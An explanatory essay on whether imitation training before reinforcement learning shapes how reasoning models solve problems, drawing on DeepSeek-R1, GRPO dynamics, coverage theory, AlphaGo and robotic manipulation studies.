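# Imitation before reinforcement learning: does the starting point decide how a model solves problems?

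## What does it mean for a model to be in the right basin?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the network gives every possible next token a probability, and a program draws one. Developers first train the network to predict a very large body of ordinary text. This stage is called pre-training, and it produces a base model. A reasoning model writes out a long solution before it commits to an answer. To make one, developers usually add two more stages after pre-training. The model first imitates worked solutions, then attempts problems itself while a program rewards the attempts that end in the right answer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calls this sequence the dominant recipe since DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in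 January 2025.

In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the usual reason for training a model by imitation before reinforcement learning (RL). Imitation gets the model to the point where it can solve some problems. After that, it does better to learn from its own attempts, because its strengths differ from those of the people it copied. Practitioners often describe this as a landscape in which imitation puts the model in the right valley, or "basin", and RL takes it to the bottom. This image is hard to test, partly because "basin" has several meanings and partly because the image combines claims that could be true or false separately.

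### One problem, two kinds of training

A shop sells pens at £3 and notebooks at £5. Someone buys nine items for £35. How many are notebooks?

One way to solve this is to pretend that all nine items are pens. They would cost £27, which is £8 short, and exchanging a pen for a notebook adds £2, so there are four notebooks. Another way is to guess and check. Three notebooks and six pens cost £33, which is too little, while four notebooks and five pens cost £35. The exchange method and guess-and-check are strategies, meaning recognisable ways of solving a class of problems.

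In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developers supply the question together with a written solution, say one that uses the exchange method. The training program works through the solution and adjusts the network's weights so that each token becomes more probable, given the question and the tokens before it. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, write the quantity to minimise as

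L(θ) = −E [ Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎, x) ]

Here x is the question, y the example solution, yₜ its t-th token, θ the weights, and π_θ the probability the model assigns. E is an average over the examples. Suppose the solution begins with the word "Pretend", and the base model gives that word a probability of 2%. The word then contributes −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 40%, it contributes about 0.9. The formula has no term for whether the answer, four, is right, so a solution that ended in "five" would train the model in the same way.

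The teacher is the human or model that wrote the solutions. When the teacher is another model, usually a stronger one, imitation is called distillation. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on this kind of training, imitation can teach a model whatever someone can demonstrate, but not what someone can only judge.

RL needs no worked solution to the pen problem, only the number 4. The model writes a complete attempt, called a rollout, and a checking program compares the final answer with the correct one, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A common algorithm for turning these rewards into training is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). It samples a group of rollouts for each question and gives rollout i an "advantage", which is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

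Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of sixteen rollouts reach the correct answer of four notebooks, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct rollouts more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. GRPO also clips the update, which limits how far one step can move the model, and it usually includes a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from a reference model. In one of its runs, DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty did not tie the model to its starting point.

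Suppose three of the four correct rollouts used the exchange method and one used guess-and-check. All four receive the same advantage because the reward depends only on the answer. Any shift between the two methods therefore has to come from how often the model tries each one and how often each succeeds.

A model's chance of ever earning a reward depends on the number of attempts as well as on its skill. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

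pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves the pen problem 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5%, but its pass@16 is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%, and its pass@64 is about 96%. So RL may still get correct rollouts fairly often from a problem that looks hopeless on a single try. The formula applies to one problem at a time, and it can be badly misleading if applied to an average over many problems. DeepSeek-R1 has a pass@1 of 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. If every problem had that success rate, pass@64 would be practically 100%. It is actually 90.0%, which means the model failed a tenth of the problems in all 64 attempts.

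### DeepSeek's two models

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the best-known model trained by imitation before reinforcement learning, along with a companion model that skipped the imitation phase. Both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters.

R1-Zero went straight from pre-training to RL. The developers prompted it to reason first and then answer, in marked sections, but deliberately gave no advice on how to reason. The reward was based on the answer and the format. During training, the model's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to the revised paper (71.0% in the original). Its rollouts grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent.

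R1-Zero's output was also hard to read, and it mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek therefore began with a short imitation phase on thousands of examples generated by R1-Zero itself. The developers sampled several solutions to each problem and kept the correct and readable ones. Annotators rewrote some of these in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. After a round of RL, the developers collected about 600,000 correct reasoning solutions from the new model and added about 200,000 examples of other kinds. They then went back to the base model, trained it on the whole set, and ran RL a second time.

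R1 first imitated the outputs of a model trained with RL from the same base, after their prose had been tidied up. The imitation phase therefore passed on ways of reasoning that RL had already found, rather than those of a stronger teacher.

The two finished models compare as follows.

| Test | What it measures | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 77.9 | 79.8 |
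| CNMO 2024 | competition mathematics | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming problems | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval | following instructions on format | 46.6 | 83.3 |

R1 is far better than R1-Zero at following instructions and clearly better at programming. In mathematics and science the results are mixed, and R1-Zero, which had no imitation phase, scores higher on two of the tests. On the AIME, R1 scored 59.0% after the initial imitation phase and 74.0% after the first round of RL, still a little below R1-Zero. On the hard LiveCodeBench problems, it already scored higher than R1-Zero after imitation alone, with 23.2% against 17.1%. These numbers can't settle the value of an imitation phase, because the two training runs differed in several other ways, but they make it difficult to claim that good mathematical reasoning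 requires one.

"Without imitation" also needs qualifying. Pre-training is itself a form of imitation, and recent web text may include reasoning written by other models. To guard against the influence of such text, DeepSeek ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model released before the first commercial reasoning model. After RL, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version. The result suggests that RL can do a good deal without copied reasoning traces, though the score is far below the 77.9% reached by DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger model.

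### Three meanings of "basin"

In the most literal sense, a basin is a region in the space of the network's possible weights. Each setting of the weights is a point in this space, which has billions of dimensions, and each point has a loss. Two points are in the same basin if they can be joined by a path along which the loss stays low. A simple check is to blend the weights of two trained models, 90% of one and 10% of the other, then 80% and 20%, and so on. If the loss stays low throughout, the models share a basin. If it rises in the middle, they may still share one, because a curved path might avoid the high loss on the straight line between them. Research from well before the current recipe found that pre-training could select a basin in this sense.

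A behavioural basin is a set of starting models (models as they are when RL begins) that a given RL procedure leads to the same final strategy. For example, if every model that begins with some habit of guessing and checking ends up using guess-and-check on nearly every problem, those models form a behavioural basin for that strategy. The basin's boundary depends on the RL procedure, so more training steps or a different set of problems could move it. Because rollouts are random, a model near the boundary might end up with different strategies in different runs.

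*POPE* (2026), a study of RL on hard problems, describes something like a bad behavioural basin. After an imitation phase, the model concentrated its probability on a narrow set of tokens, and RL then got stuck in what the paper calls a "locally consistent but globally suboptimal mode". A fixed way of reasoning could plausibly explain the plateau, but this is an interpretation, because the evidence was the share of hard problems solved and the spread of the token probabilities.

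People also use "the right basin" more loosely, to mean any model from which RL reaches a high score, whatever strategy the model uses. Such a model might be a good start because it writes its answers where the checker can find them, or because its attempts are varied. It doesn't need a high score before RL. According to *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, the version of a model that scores best after imitation is often not the best one to start RL from.

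Being in the right basin in one of these senses doesn't guarantee being in it in the others. Two models on opposite sides of a ridge in weight space could both end up using the exchange method. Two models with nearly identical weights could also learn different methods during RL because one of them, by chance, tried a successful strategy early. The claim that the starting point decides how a model solves problems is about behavioural basins, so weights and scores provide only indirect evidence about it.

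### Four claims inside one

In the common account, imitation puts the model near a good strategy, and RL keeps that strategy and improves it. Many versions also include the claim that a better teacher gives the model a better starting point. Any one of these three claims can be false even if the other two are true.

Placement is the claim that imitation moves the model to a good strategy before RL begins. We can test this by sampling attempts before and after the imitation phase and counting how often the strategy appears. Two findings would count against placement: the base model already used the strategy just as often, or the model learned only the teacher's wording. For example, a model that learned only the wording might write "let me check" and then repeat its previous line. It might also use the exchange method for pens and notebooks but go back to its old method when the same puzzle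 is about hens and goats.

Persistence is the claim that RL preserves the strategy a model learned by imitation. It can be false even when scores rise during RL. Suppose some copies of a model imitate guess-and-check, others imitate the exchange method, and after identical RL nearly all of them use the exchange method. Imitation may have helped them get started, but it did not decide how they solve problems. Persistence can also be undesirable. If RL preserves a poor strategy that the model learned from its teacher, that is evidence for persistence but against placement.

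A rising score is not enough to show refinement, the claim that RL makes the strategy work better, because the score can also rise when the model changes how often it uses each strategy. A model's accuracy is the sum, over its strategies, of how often it uses each one multiplied by how often that one succeeds. Suppose a model uses the exchange method in 60% of attempts and succeeds in half of those, and guesses in the other 40% and succeeds in a tenth of those. Its accuracy is 34%. If RL raises the share of the exchange method to 95% and changes nothing else, accuracy climbs to 48% through selection among existing strategies, although the model carries out neither method any better than before. Refinement in the strict sense means that the success rate within the strategy goes up, for instance because the model makes fewer arithmetic slips. Flat success rates within each strategy would be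 evidence against refinement, and so would gains that come from a new strategy.

The claim about teacher strength is that solutions from a stronger teacher give RL a better start. To test it, researchers would keep the base model, the problems and the number of examples the same, change only the teacher, and compare results after RL. The claim would be in doubt if the weaker teacher led to equal or better results, even if the stronger teacher's model was ahead before RL. DeepSeek found that a small model gained more from distillation than from RL of its own, but that doesn't test this claim because it compares imitation with RL, not different starting points for RL.

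### What a fair test would need

The ideal experiment begins with copies of a single base model. Each copy imitates solutions to the same problems, with the same amount of text and the same answer format, but a different strategy. One more copy learns only the format. All the copies then go through RL with the same problems, reward, settings and number of rollouts, and the experimenters repeat every run several times to see how much the results vary by chance. Before, during and after RL, they record the score and label the strategies in a sample of attempts on new problems. If the final strategy consistently depends on the starting point across repeats, the starting points lie in different behavioural basins. If all the copies end up with the same strategy, they started in the same basin, even if their early scores differed widely.

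*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), a study of agents that learn to navigate software screens, came close to half of this design. It ran RL from five versions of a model, trained for between one and five passes through the same imitation data. The version trained for one pass began RL with a lower reward, but learned faster and finished with the highest reward of the five. The starting point therefore affected the final reward, but we can't tell from reward alone whether the five agents navigated the screens by different methods.

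Imperfect comparisons have some recurring problems, and the two DeepSeek models illustrate most of them. The most common problem is output format. If a rollout solves the pen problem but puts the answer somewhere the checking program does not read, the reward is 0. A brief imitation phase that fixes this can have a large effect without changing the model's reasoning. *What Broke & Why* reports that a search agent needed imitation before its outputs were well-formed enough to grade in RL. R1-Zero avoided the worst of this because part of its reward was for format, but the proper control would still be a copy trained on format alone.

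It is hard to equalise compute when comparing models with different starting points. DeepSeek spent about 101,000 GPU-hours on training R1-Zero and 41,000 on R1, but the difference doesn't show how much compute the imitation phase saved, because R1's first examples came from R1-Zero and R1 therefore benefited from the longer run. The rewards differed too, since R1's included a bonus for keeping to one language, which by DeepSeek's own test slightly lowers performance. The developers had also removed solutions with wrong answers from R1's examples. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) warns that a comparison that does not report the source of its data may credit one stage of training with gains that came from another. The imitation loss is the same whether the data are human answers or solutions already filtered by a reward, but the information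 in them is different.

Short RL runs are perhaps the most serious problem for claims about persistence. During R1-Zero's training, the word "wait", a rough sign that a model is reconsidering its work, was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common only after step 8,000. A researcher who stopped after a few hundred steps would have found the original habits intact and might have concluded that RL doesn't change them. Stopping early can also reverse a ranking. It would have done so for the screen-navigation agents, because the eventual winner started out behind.

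## Why would the starting point matter to reinforcement learning?

RL of the kind described above trains a model only on its own rollouts. If no rollout for the pen problem uses the exchange method, no reward for that problem can directly make the method more probable. So the starting model determines which methods RL can directly reinforce at first. It is less clear that the starting model also determines the final one, because a small advantage can grow over thousands of training steps.

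### RL can only reinforce what the model samples

Suppose GRPO draws a group of eight rollouts per problem, and the model uses some strategy with probability s in each. As with pass@k, the chance that at least one rollout uses it is 1 − (1 − s)⁸. A strategy used in 1% of rollouts appears in 7.7% of groups, and one used in 0.01% of rollouts appears in 0.08% of groups, or one in 1,250.

GRPO can reinforce a strategy that appears in the group only if the rewards in that group differ. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) point out in *F-GRPO* that when all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group gives no learning signal. The model therefore learns nothing from eight failures or from eight successes, even if one of the successes used a new and more reliable method. But one correct rollout among seven wrong ones gets an advantage of about +2.65, so GRPO strongly reinforces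 a rare strategy when it solves a problem on which the model's usual strategy fails.

A bigger risk for rare strategies comes from groups that do produce a signal but don't contain them. If μ is the chance that a rollout is correct and τ is the chance that it is correct and uses the rare strategy, Plyusov and colleagues show that a group of N rollouts has mixed rewards but misses the rare correct strategy with probability

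(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and 1% of all rollouts solve it by the exchange method. The probability that a group contains both correct and incorrect rollouts but no exchange-method solution is 49% with two rollouts, 92% with eight, 72% with 32, and below 1% with 512. It is lower with two rollouts than with eight mainly because two rewards are often equal, which gives no signal. Group sizes that are practical and give a signal on most problems can therefore be the worst ones for a rare strategy. When a group gives a signal but misses the rare strategy, the update makes the sampled correct solutions more probable, and because probabilities add up to one, the unsampled correct solutions can become less probable. The same team simulated a policy that chose among 128,000 actions, of which 10,000 were correct. The total probability of a correct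 action rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a small subset of the correct actions. They warn against applying the exact group sizes to language models.

Penalising wrong answers doesn't reliably help rare strategies either. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) finds that when an update lowers the probability of a token from a failed rollout, the freed probability goes disproportionately to tokens that were already likely, so a rare alternative gains little.

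These figures are for one problem at a time, which makes the odds look somewhat worse than they are. A strategy with a 0.01% share would appear about 0.8 times on average in a training step that covers 1,000 problems with eight rollouts each. The model also uses the same weights for every problem, so a success with the exchange method on a problem about pens could make the method more common on problems about hens and goats. But shared weights can spread the common strategy in the same way.

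### A rare but better strategy is delayed

A model with only two strategies shows how long a rare one might take to spread. Strategy A has share p and success rate a. Strategy B has the remaining share, 1 − p, and success rate b. The only thing training can change is the log-odds of A, θ = ln(p/(1 − p)). The expected reward is

J = pa + (1 − p)b

Plain policy gradient, the simplest form of RL for such a model, changes θ at a rate equal to the slope of J:

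dθ/dt = p(1 − p)(a − b)

A change in θ changes the share by p(1 − p) times as much, so

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²(a − b)

The factor p(1 − p) appears twice, first because a strategy that the model rarely samples contributes little to the update, and again because a given change in log-odds changes p much less when p is near zero than when it is near one half.

If A is better than B, the right-hand side is positive for every p between 0 and 1. A's share therefore always grows, however small it is at the start. The time it takes to get from p₀ to one half is

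T = [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)] / (a − b)

When p₀ is small, the first term dominates, so a strategy that starts ten times rarer takes about ten times as long. If A succeeds 90% of the time and B 50%, A needs about 33 units of time when it starts with a 10% share, 270 with 1% and 2,530 with 0.1%. The length of a unit depends on the learning rate.

The waiting time depends heavily on the form of the update. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) also treats a model as a mixture of strategies, and analyses an idealised GRPO with unlimited samples and a KL penalty. This version of GRPO is equivalent to a natural policy gradient, which corrects for the flattening near zero. In the two-strategy model with a weak penalty, the log-odds of A then rise at the constant rate a − b, so the waiting time grows only with the logarithm of A's rarity. Imitating solutions that use A has a similar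 effect, because it raises the log-odds at the rate 1 − p even if the model never samples A.

| Starting share of A | Plain policy gradient | Idealised GRPO | Imitating A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 1% | 108 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 6.9 | 7.9 |

Each entry is the time to reach one half, and the entries for the two kinds of RL must also be divided by a − b. Units differ between columns, so only the growth down each column is meaningful. Real GRPO probably lies between the two RL columns. It normalises rewards, which helps rare successes, but it uses a handful of rollouts per problem rather than an unlimited number, and the logarithmic result doesn't help if a strategy is never sampled.

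Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a similar gap between RL and imitation. They showed that the expected policy gradient for an input nearly vanishes when the rewards of the model's outputs have a small standard deviation (SD), even if the average reward is poor. For linear models with unrelated inputs and a small learning rate, the time RL takes to learn the right output is at least on the order of 1/SD², while imitation takes at most on the order of ln(1/SD). When rewards are 0 or 1 and successes are rare, SD² is roughly the success rate p, so their RL bound has the same 1/p form as the first column of the table.

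To check whether poor sampling was the whole explanation, they also trained small classifiers with few enough possible outputs to calculate the gradient exactly instead of estimating it from samples. RL still failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time on inputs where the model had learned to give the correct label a low probability, whereas imitation reached a high reward quickly. In text generation with T5-base, a small language model, a short imitation phase reduced the number of inputs with nearly uniform rewards. On one question-answering dataset, after imitation on 1% of the examples for 40% of the usual steps, RL reached 96% of the reward it reached after the full imitation phase. This suggests that an imitation phase can help simply by making successes frequent enough for RL to learn from.

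Errors in the reward also mostly cause delay. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models GRPO with a checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones. The outcome depends on the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If this difference is positive, these errors mainly slow learning; if it is negative, wrong answers take over. The two-strategy model gives the same result, because such a checker multiplies a − b by that difference. A difference of 0.5 doubles every waiting time without changing which strategy ends up in the majority.

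If a and b are equal, the expected update is zero, and each strategy keeps its starting share apart from random drift from sampling. So a strategy learned by imitation may survive RL because the alternatives were no better at earning the reward.

### When delay becomes lock-in

The explanation so far assumes that each strategy has a fixed success rate. In practice, a model may get better at a strategy by using it, because RL also reinforces the more careful attempts at that strategy. A strategy that would be better in the end can therefore start with a lower success rate.

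Suppose B always succeeds half the time, while A starts at 10% and could reach 90%. Let E be the amount of practice with A, where one unit of time spent entirely on A adds one unit of practice, and let A's success rate be

a = 0.9 − 0.8e^(−E/20)

These numbers are only illustrative. A overtakes B after about 14 units of practice, but until then every update reduces A's share, so practice accumulates more slowly.

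If A starts with half the rollouts, its share falls to about 16% before it becomes the better strategy. Its share returns to one half after about 130 units of time and keeps growing. If A starts with 1%, its share falls below 0.1%. It needs about 9,000 units to match B's success rate and about 20,000 to reach half the rollouts. A strategy that also started with 1% of the rollouts but already succeeded 90% of the time would have needed 270.

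In the smooth equations, A's share never reaches zero, so even this is only a delay. In a real run with eight rollouts per problem, a share below 0.1% means that A appears in fewer than one group in a hundred, and at first most of those attempts fail. Training would normally stop long before A recovered. Whether A is delayed or locked out therefore depends partly on how long training runs. The two starting models are in different behavioural basins for a run of 1,000 units, one leading to A and the other to B, but in the same basin for a run of 100,000 units.

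Imitation could prevent this lock-in by giving A a larger share, or by making the model good enough at A from the start that RL never reduces A's share. But if the teacher used B, the same mechanism would lead RL to reinforce B, and the model would not get the practice it needs with A.

### Evidence that early success crowds out other learning

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, studied a closely related problem at DeepMind, before the current reasoning models. They asked why RL agents often learn one thing at a time, with long plateaus in between, even when learning several things in parallel would be faster. Their smallest example has two situations and two actions, with a different correct action in each situation. Part of the policy is specific to each situation, but both situations share one parameter that makes the first action more likely everywhere. If J₁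 and J₂ are the chances of acting correctly in the two situations, policy gradient gives

dJ₁/dt = 2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

and the same equation with the roles exchanged for J₂. The first term has the same shape as in the two-strategy model. The second comes from the shared parameter, because learning one situation pushes the other in the wrong direction. Suppose the agent is right 50% of the time in situation 1 and 10% of the time in situation 2. J₁ then rises at a rate of about 0.10, while J₂ falls at about 0.006, although the agent is training on both situations.

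Schaul and colleagues call this a winner-take-all region. After the agent has learned situation 1, it has to learn situation 2 from an even lower level than at the start. They show that more than half of the starting points with low performance in both situations lie in such a region, if those points are spread evenly over the possible balances between the two. In simulations that started from low performance, a fifth of the runs went through a plateau where the rate of improvement fell to 0.00001 or less. Runs that started with more unequal performance were more likely to hit a slow plateau. With eight situations, the plateaus became exponentially longer as training went on.

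The plateaus depend on both interference through shared parameters and training data that come from the agent's own behaviour. Supervised learning with the same shared parameter had no plateaus, because its updates do not shrink when the agent rarely acts correctly. Collecting the RL data with uniformly random actions also removed the plateaus. This supports the idea that the starting point matters especially when a model learns from its own attempts.

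The example is about different situations rather than rival strategies for the same problem. In the two-situation model, every plateau eventually ends because the only stable end state is perfect performance in both situations. Schaul and colleagues also note that plateaus don't occur everywhere in deep RL.

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, looked for the same effects in language models. They trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems. For each training problem, they saved four solutions from the model before RL and tracked how probable those solutions were during RL. The correct ones became less probable. Average accuracy rose on four sets of test problems, but pass@256 fell below its starting value after about 300 steps. Accuracy improved mainly on problems that the starting model already solved often, and the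 models tended to apply the reasoning strategies from those problems to other problems.

Across pairs of checkpoints, pass@k tended to fall more when earlier correct solutions lost more probability. This is only a correlation, and a saved solution can become less probable because its wording changes, even if its strategy survives. The pattern is still what one would expect if success on some problems made rare solutions to others less probable. Nguyen and colleagues improved pass@k by concentrating training on problems with low success rates and adding a term that preserved earlier behaviour.

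### A KL penalty ties the model to its start

With a KL penalty, RL maximises

J(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model during training, π_ref is the reference model, usually the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective takes each response's starting probability, multiplies it by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If we apply the penalty to the shares in the two-strategy model, the optimum is

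final odds of A = starting odds of A × e^((a − b)/β)

If A again succeeds 90% of the time and B 50%, with β = 0.1, the penalty allows the odds of A to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. A 50% starting share then ends at 98%, a 1% share at 36%, and a 0.1% share at 5%. The penalty makes this effect of the starting point permanent, so more training does not change these figures. Without the penalty, A would eventually take over in all three cases, and a low starting share would only delay it. The starting share matters much less when the penalty is weaker. With β = 0.04, even the 1% share ends above 99%.

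The penalty also does much more to keep a rare strategy from growing than to keep it from disappearing. Raising a strategy from 1% to 99% adds about 4.5 to the KL term, while dropping it from 1% to zero adds only 0.01. This may partly explain why Nguyen and colleagues found that KL penalties and clipping failed to stop the loss of earlier solutions.

If developers update the reference model during training, as DeepSeek did, the limit moves with it. In the example with a 1% start and β = 0.1, replacing the reference model once, after the trained model had reached its optimum, would let A's share rise from 36% to 97%.

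### What the coverage theorems prove

Theorists describe a good starting model by its coverage, which is how much probability it gives to good responses. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure this with a coverage coefficient. For each response, they divide its probability under the best model allowed by the KL penalty by its probability under the starting model, then take the largest ratio. If the best model gives a solution 50% probability and the starting model gives it 0.001%, the coefficient is at least 50,000.

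They find that a good starting model is necessary to limit computation, but not to limit the amount of reward data. An algorithm that deliberately explores can, in principle, learn from a modest number of graded answers even when coverage is poor. But in the worst case, any algorithm that grades only a small fraction of the possible responses must draw a number of samples at least proportional to the smallest of three quantities: the coverage coefficient, e^(1/(2β)), and a term that grows exponentially with the number of adjustable features. This worst case is a single prompt with one hidden good response, which the algorithm can find only by drawing very many samples or by searching blindly through parameter settings.

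Foster and colleagues assume that training adjusts only a linear layer on top of fixed features, that this layer can express the best model, and that an algorithm can learn about possible responses only by sampling them. They also give an algorithm whose computation grows polynomially with the coverage coefficient, while the amount of reward data it needs does not depend on that coefficient. GRPO, by contrast, grades every rollout it draws, so if good responses are rare, it needs both more samples and more grading. The lower bound shows that hard cases exist, but it does not show that ordinary mathematics problems are among them.

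*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyzes algorithms closer to those that developers use. It also studies linear models, and assumes that each problem has exactly one correct response, separated from the wrong ones by a fixed margin. If the starting model gives the correct response probability α, a form of policy gradient needs roughly 1/α graded attempts, up to a constant factor, to make that response likely. The number of attempts depends on rarity in the same way as in the two-strategy model. If the starting model is barely better than random guessing, α shrinks exponentially with the length of the response, and the required number of attempts can grow just as fast.

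Rewards for intermediate steps can avoid this barrier. If a response has 20 tokens with ten options for each, guessing the whole response succeeds once in 10²⁰ tries, but a checker that confirms each token as the model writes it reduces the search to about ten tries per token. How much the starting point matters therefore depends partly on the reward, and it matters most when the model is rewarded only for its final answer.

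Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask how training on examples produces good coverage in the first place. Their measure is

Cov_N = the probability, over solutions y drawn from the data distribution, that π_data(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N

where π̂ is the trained model. In words, it is the share of the data's solutions that the model makes at least N times less likely than they are in the data, so a low value is good. They prove that good coverage in this sense is both necessary and sufficient for success with best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. For GRPO they say only that some form of coverage is "thought to be necessary".

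Their main theorem is about learning from examples by next-token prediction. It assumes the class of models being trained contains the true data distribution, and its bound depends on that class's complexity. Under that assumption, coverage improves with more data at a rate that doesn't directly depend on the length of the solutions, while the usual training loss can get worse in proportion to length. In an experiment with a graph-reasoning task, coverage at times got worse during training even as the model's distance from the data distribution kept shrinking. A lower imitation loss therefore doesn't guarantee a better start for RL. The theorem also doesn't show that a model will learn strategies missing from the data, since it measures coverage relative to the data.

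The coverage measure can also fail to show that a model has lost a rare strategy. Suppose one solution in a thousand in the teacher's distribution uses the exchange method, and the model imitates 500 solutions. There is a 61% chance that none of them uses it, and a model that simply matches the observed frequencies would then give it zero probability. The coverage measure would hardly change, because the method accounts for only 0.1% of the teacher's solutions. But if the method would have become the best strategy after practice, losing it could decide the outcome of RL.

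Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* that this kind of loss can be irreversible in a simple setting. With too few demonstrations, plain imitation can drop actions that the demonstrator used, and no number of later rollouts recovers them. The paper therefore proposes an imitation objective that preserves coverage of those actions. A language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, so the exchange method would not disappear completely. But it would start RL with a very small share, and sampling it might take far longer than the run lasts.

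## What did games and robots show?

Researchers compared RL with and without an imitation phase in games and robotics years before the current reasoning models. Agents there can start RL with random weights and so behave randomly at first, which makes the contrast sharper than it can be with language models. If imitation helps mainly by making rewards frequent enough to learn from, it should matter little in tasks where random behaviour often succeeds and a great deal where it almost never does. The results mostly fit this prediction, but those from StarCraft show that the explanation is incomplete.

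### Go without human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. DeepMind's program AlphaGo first learned from human games. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it predicted the human player's move 57% of the time. They then copied its weights into a second network, which played against earlier versions of itself and received a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After this reinforcement learning, the second network won more than 80% of its games against the first.

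AlphaGo chose each move by searching ahead from the current position, using a network to suggest which moves to examine. The imitation network worked better for this than the RL network, although it was the weaker player. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because humans choose a varied set of promising moves, while RL optimises for the single best one. The result resembles the drop in pass@256 that RL caused in the language models that Nguyen and colleagues trained.

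AlphaGo Zero used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started its network with random weights and let the program play itself (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017). Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. Training then shifted the network's probabilities towards the moves these simulations favoured, and its estimate of who was winning towards the actual result. After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

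The team also trained a network with the same architecture to predict human moves, which it did with 60.4% accuracy. This network played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. This compares imitation alone with RL alone, so we can't tell from it how RL would have gone if it had started from the human-trained network.

AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used the same architecture, RL algorithm and search algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. After 40 days of training, a larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. This shows that a program can reach the highest level of Go without imitating anyone. It does not prove that the human games held Master back, because Master also used hand-designed board features and AlphaGo Zero did not.

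AlphaGo Zero discovered five corner sequences that are common in human play. After 47 hours, the sequence it played most often was one that professionals also use, but it later switched to a variation that Go players had not known. Human beginners learn "ladders", which are long capturing sequences, early on, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. RL therefore found human strategies from a random start and then abandoned some of them. It might also have abandoned them if the network had first learned them by imitation, but testing this would require a matching run from a human-trained start.

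### Demonstrations for a robot hand

A robot hand that moves its fingers at random rarely achieves anything. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, trained a simulated five-fingered hand to move a ball to a target, hammer in a nail, open a latched door and turn a pen to a given angle. They gathered 25 successful demonstrations for each task. People gave the demonstrations in virtual reality, except for the pen task, which was demonstrated by a program trained by RL.

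The hand first imitated the demonstrations and then practised with RL. During RL, an extra term in the update pulled it towards the demonstrated actions, with a weighting factor that shrank by 5% per iteration. The table gives the hours of simulated practice that each method needed to reach 90% success. A completion reward is given only for finishing the task, while a shaped reward is also given for partial progress, which the researchers define manually.

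| Task | Imitation, then RL (completion reward) | RL alone (shaped reward) | RL alone (completion reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 5.8 | 98 | never |
| Hammer | 6.1 | 50 | never |
| Door | 4.7 | 16 | never |
| Pen | 3.3 | 96 | 322 |

Demonstrations cut practice time by a factor of 3.5 to 29, even though RL alone had a more helpful reward. Yet after imitation alone, the hand usually failed at the tasks. For example, it could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it close to the nail. A starting model can evidently help RL a great deal even when it performs badly on its own.

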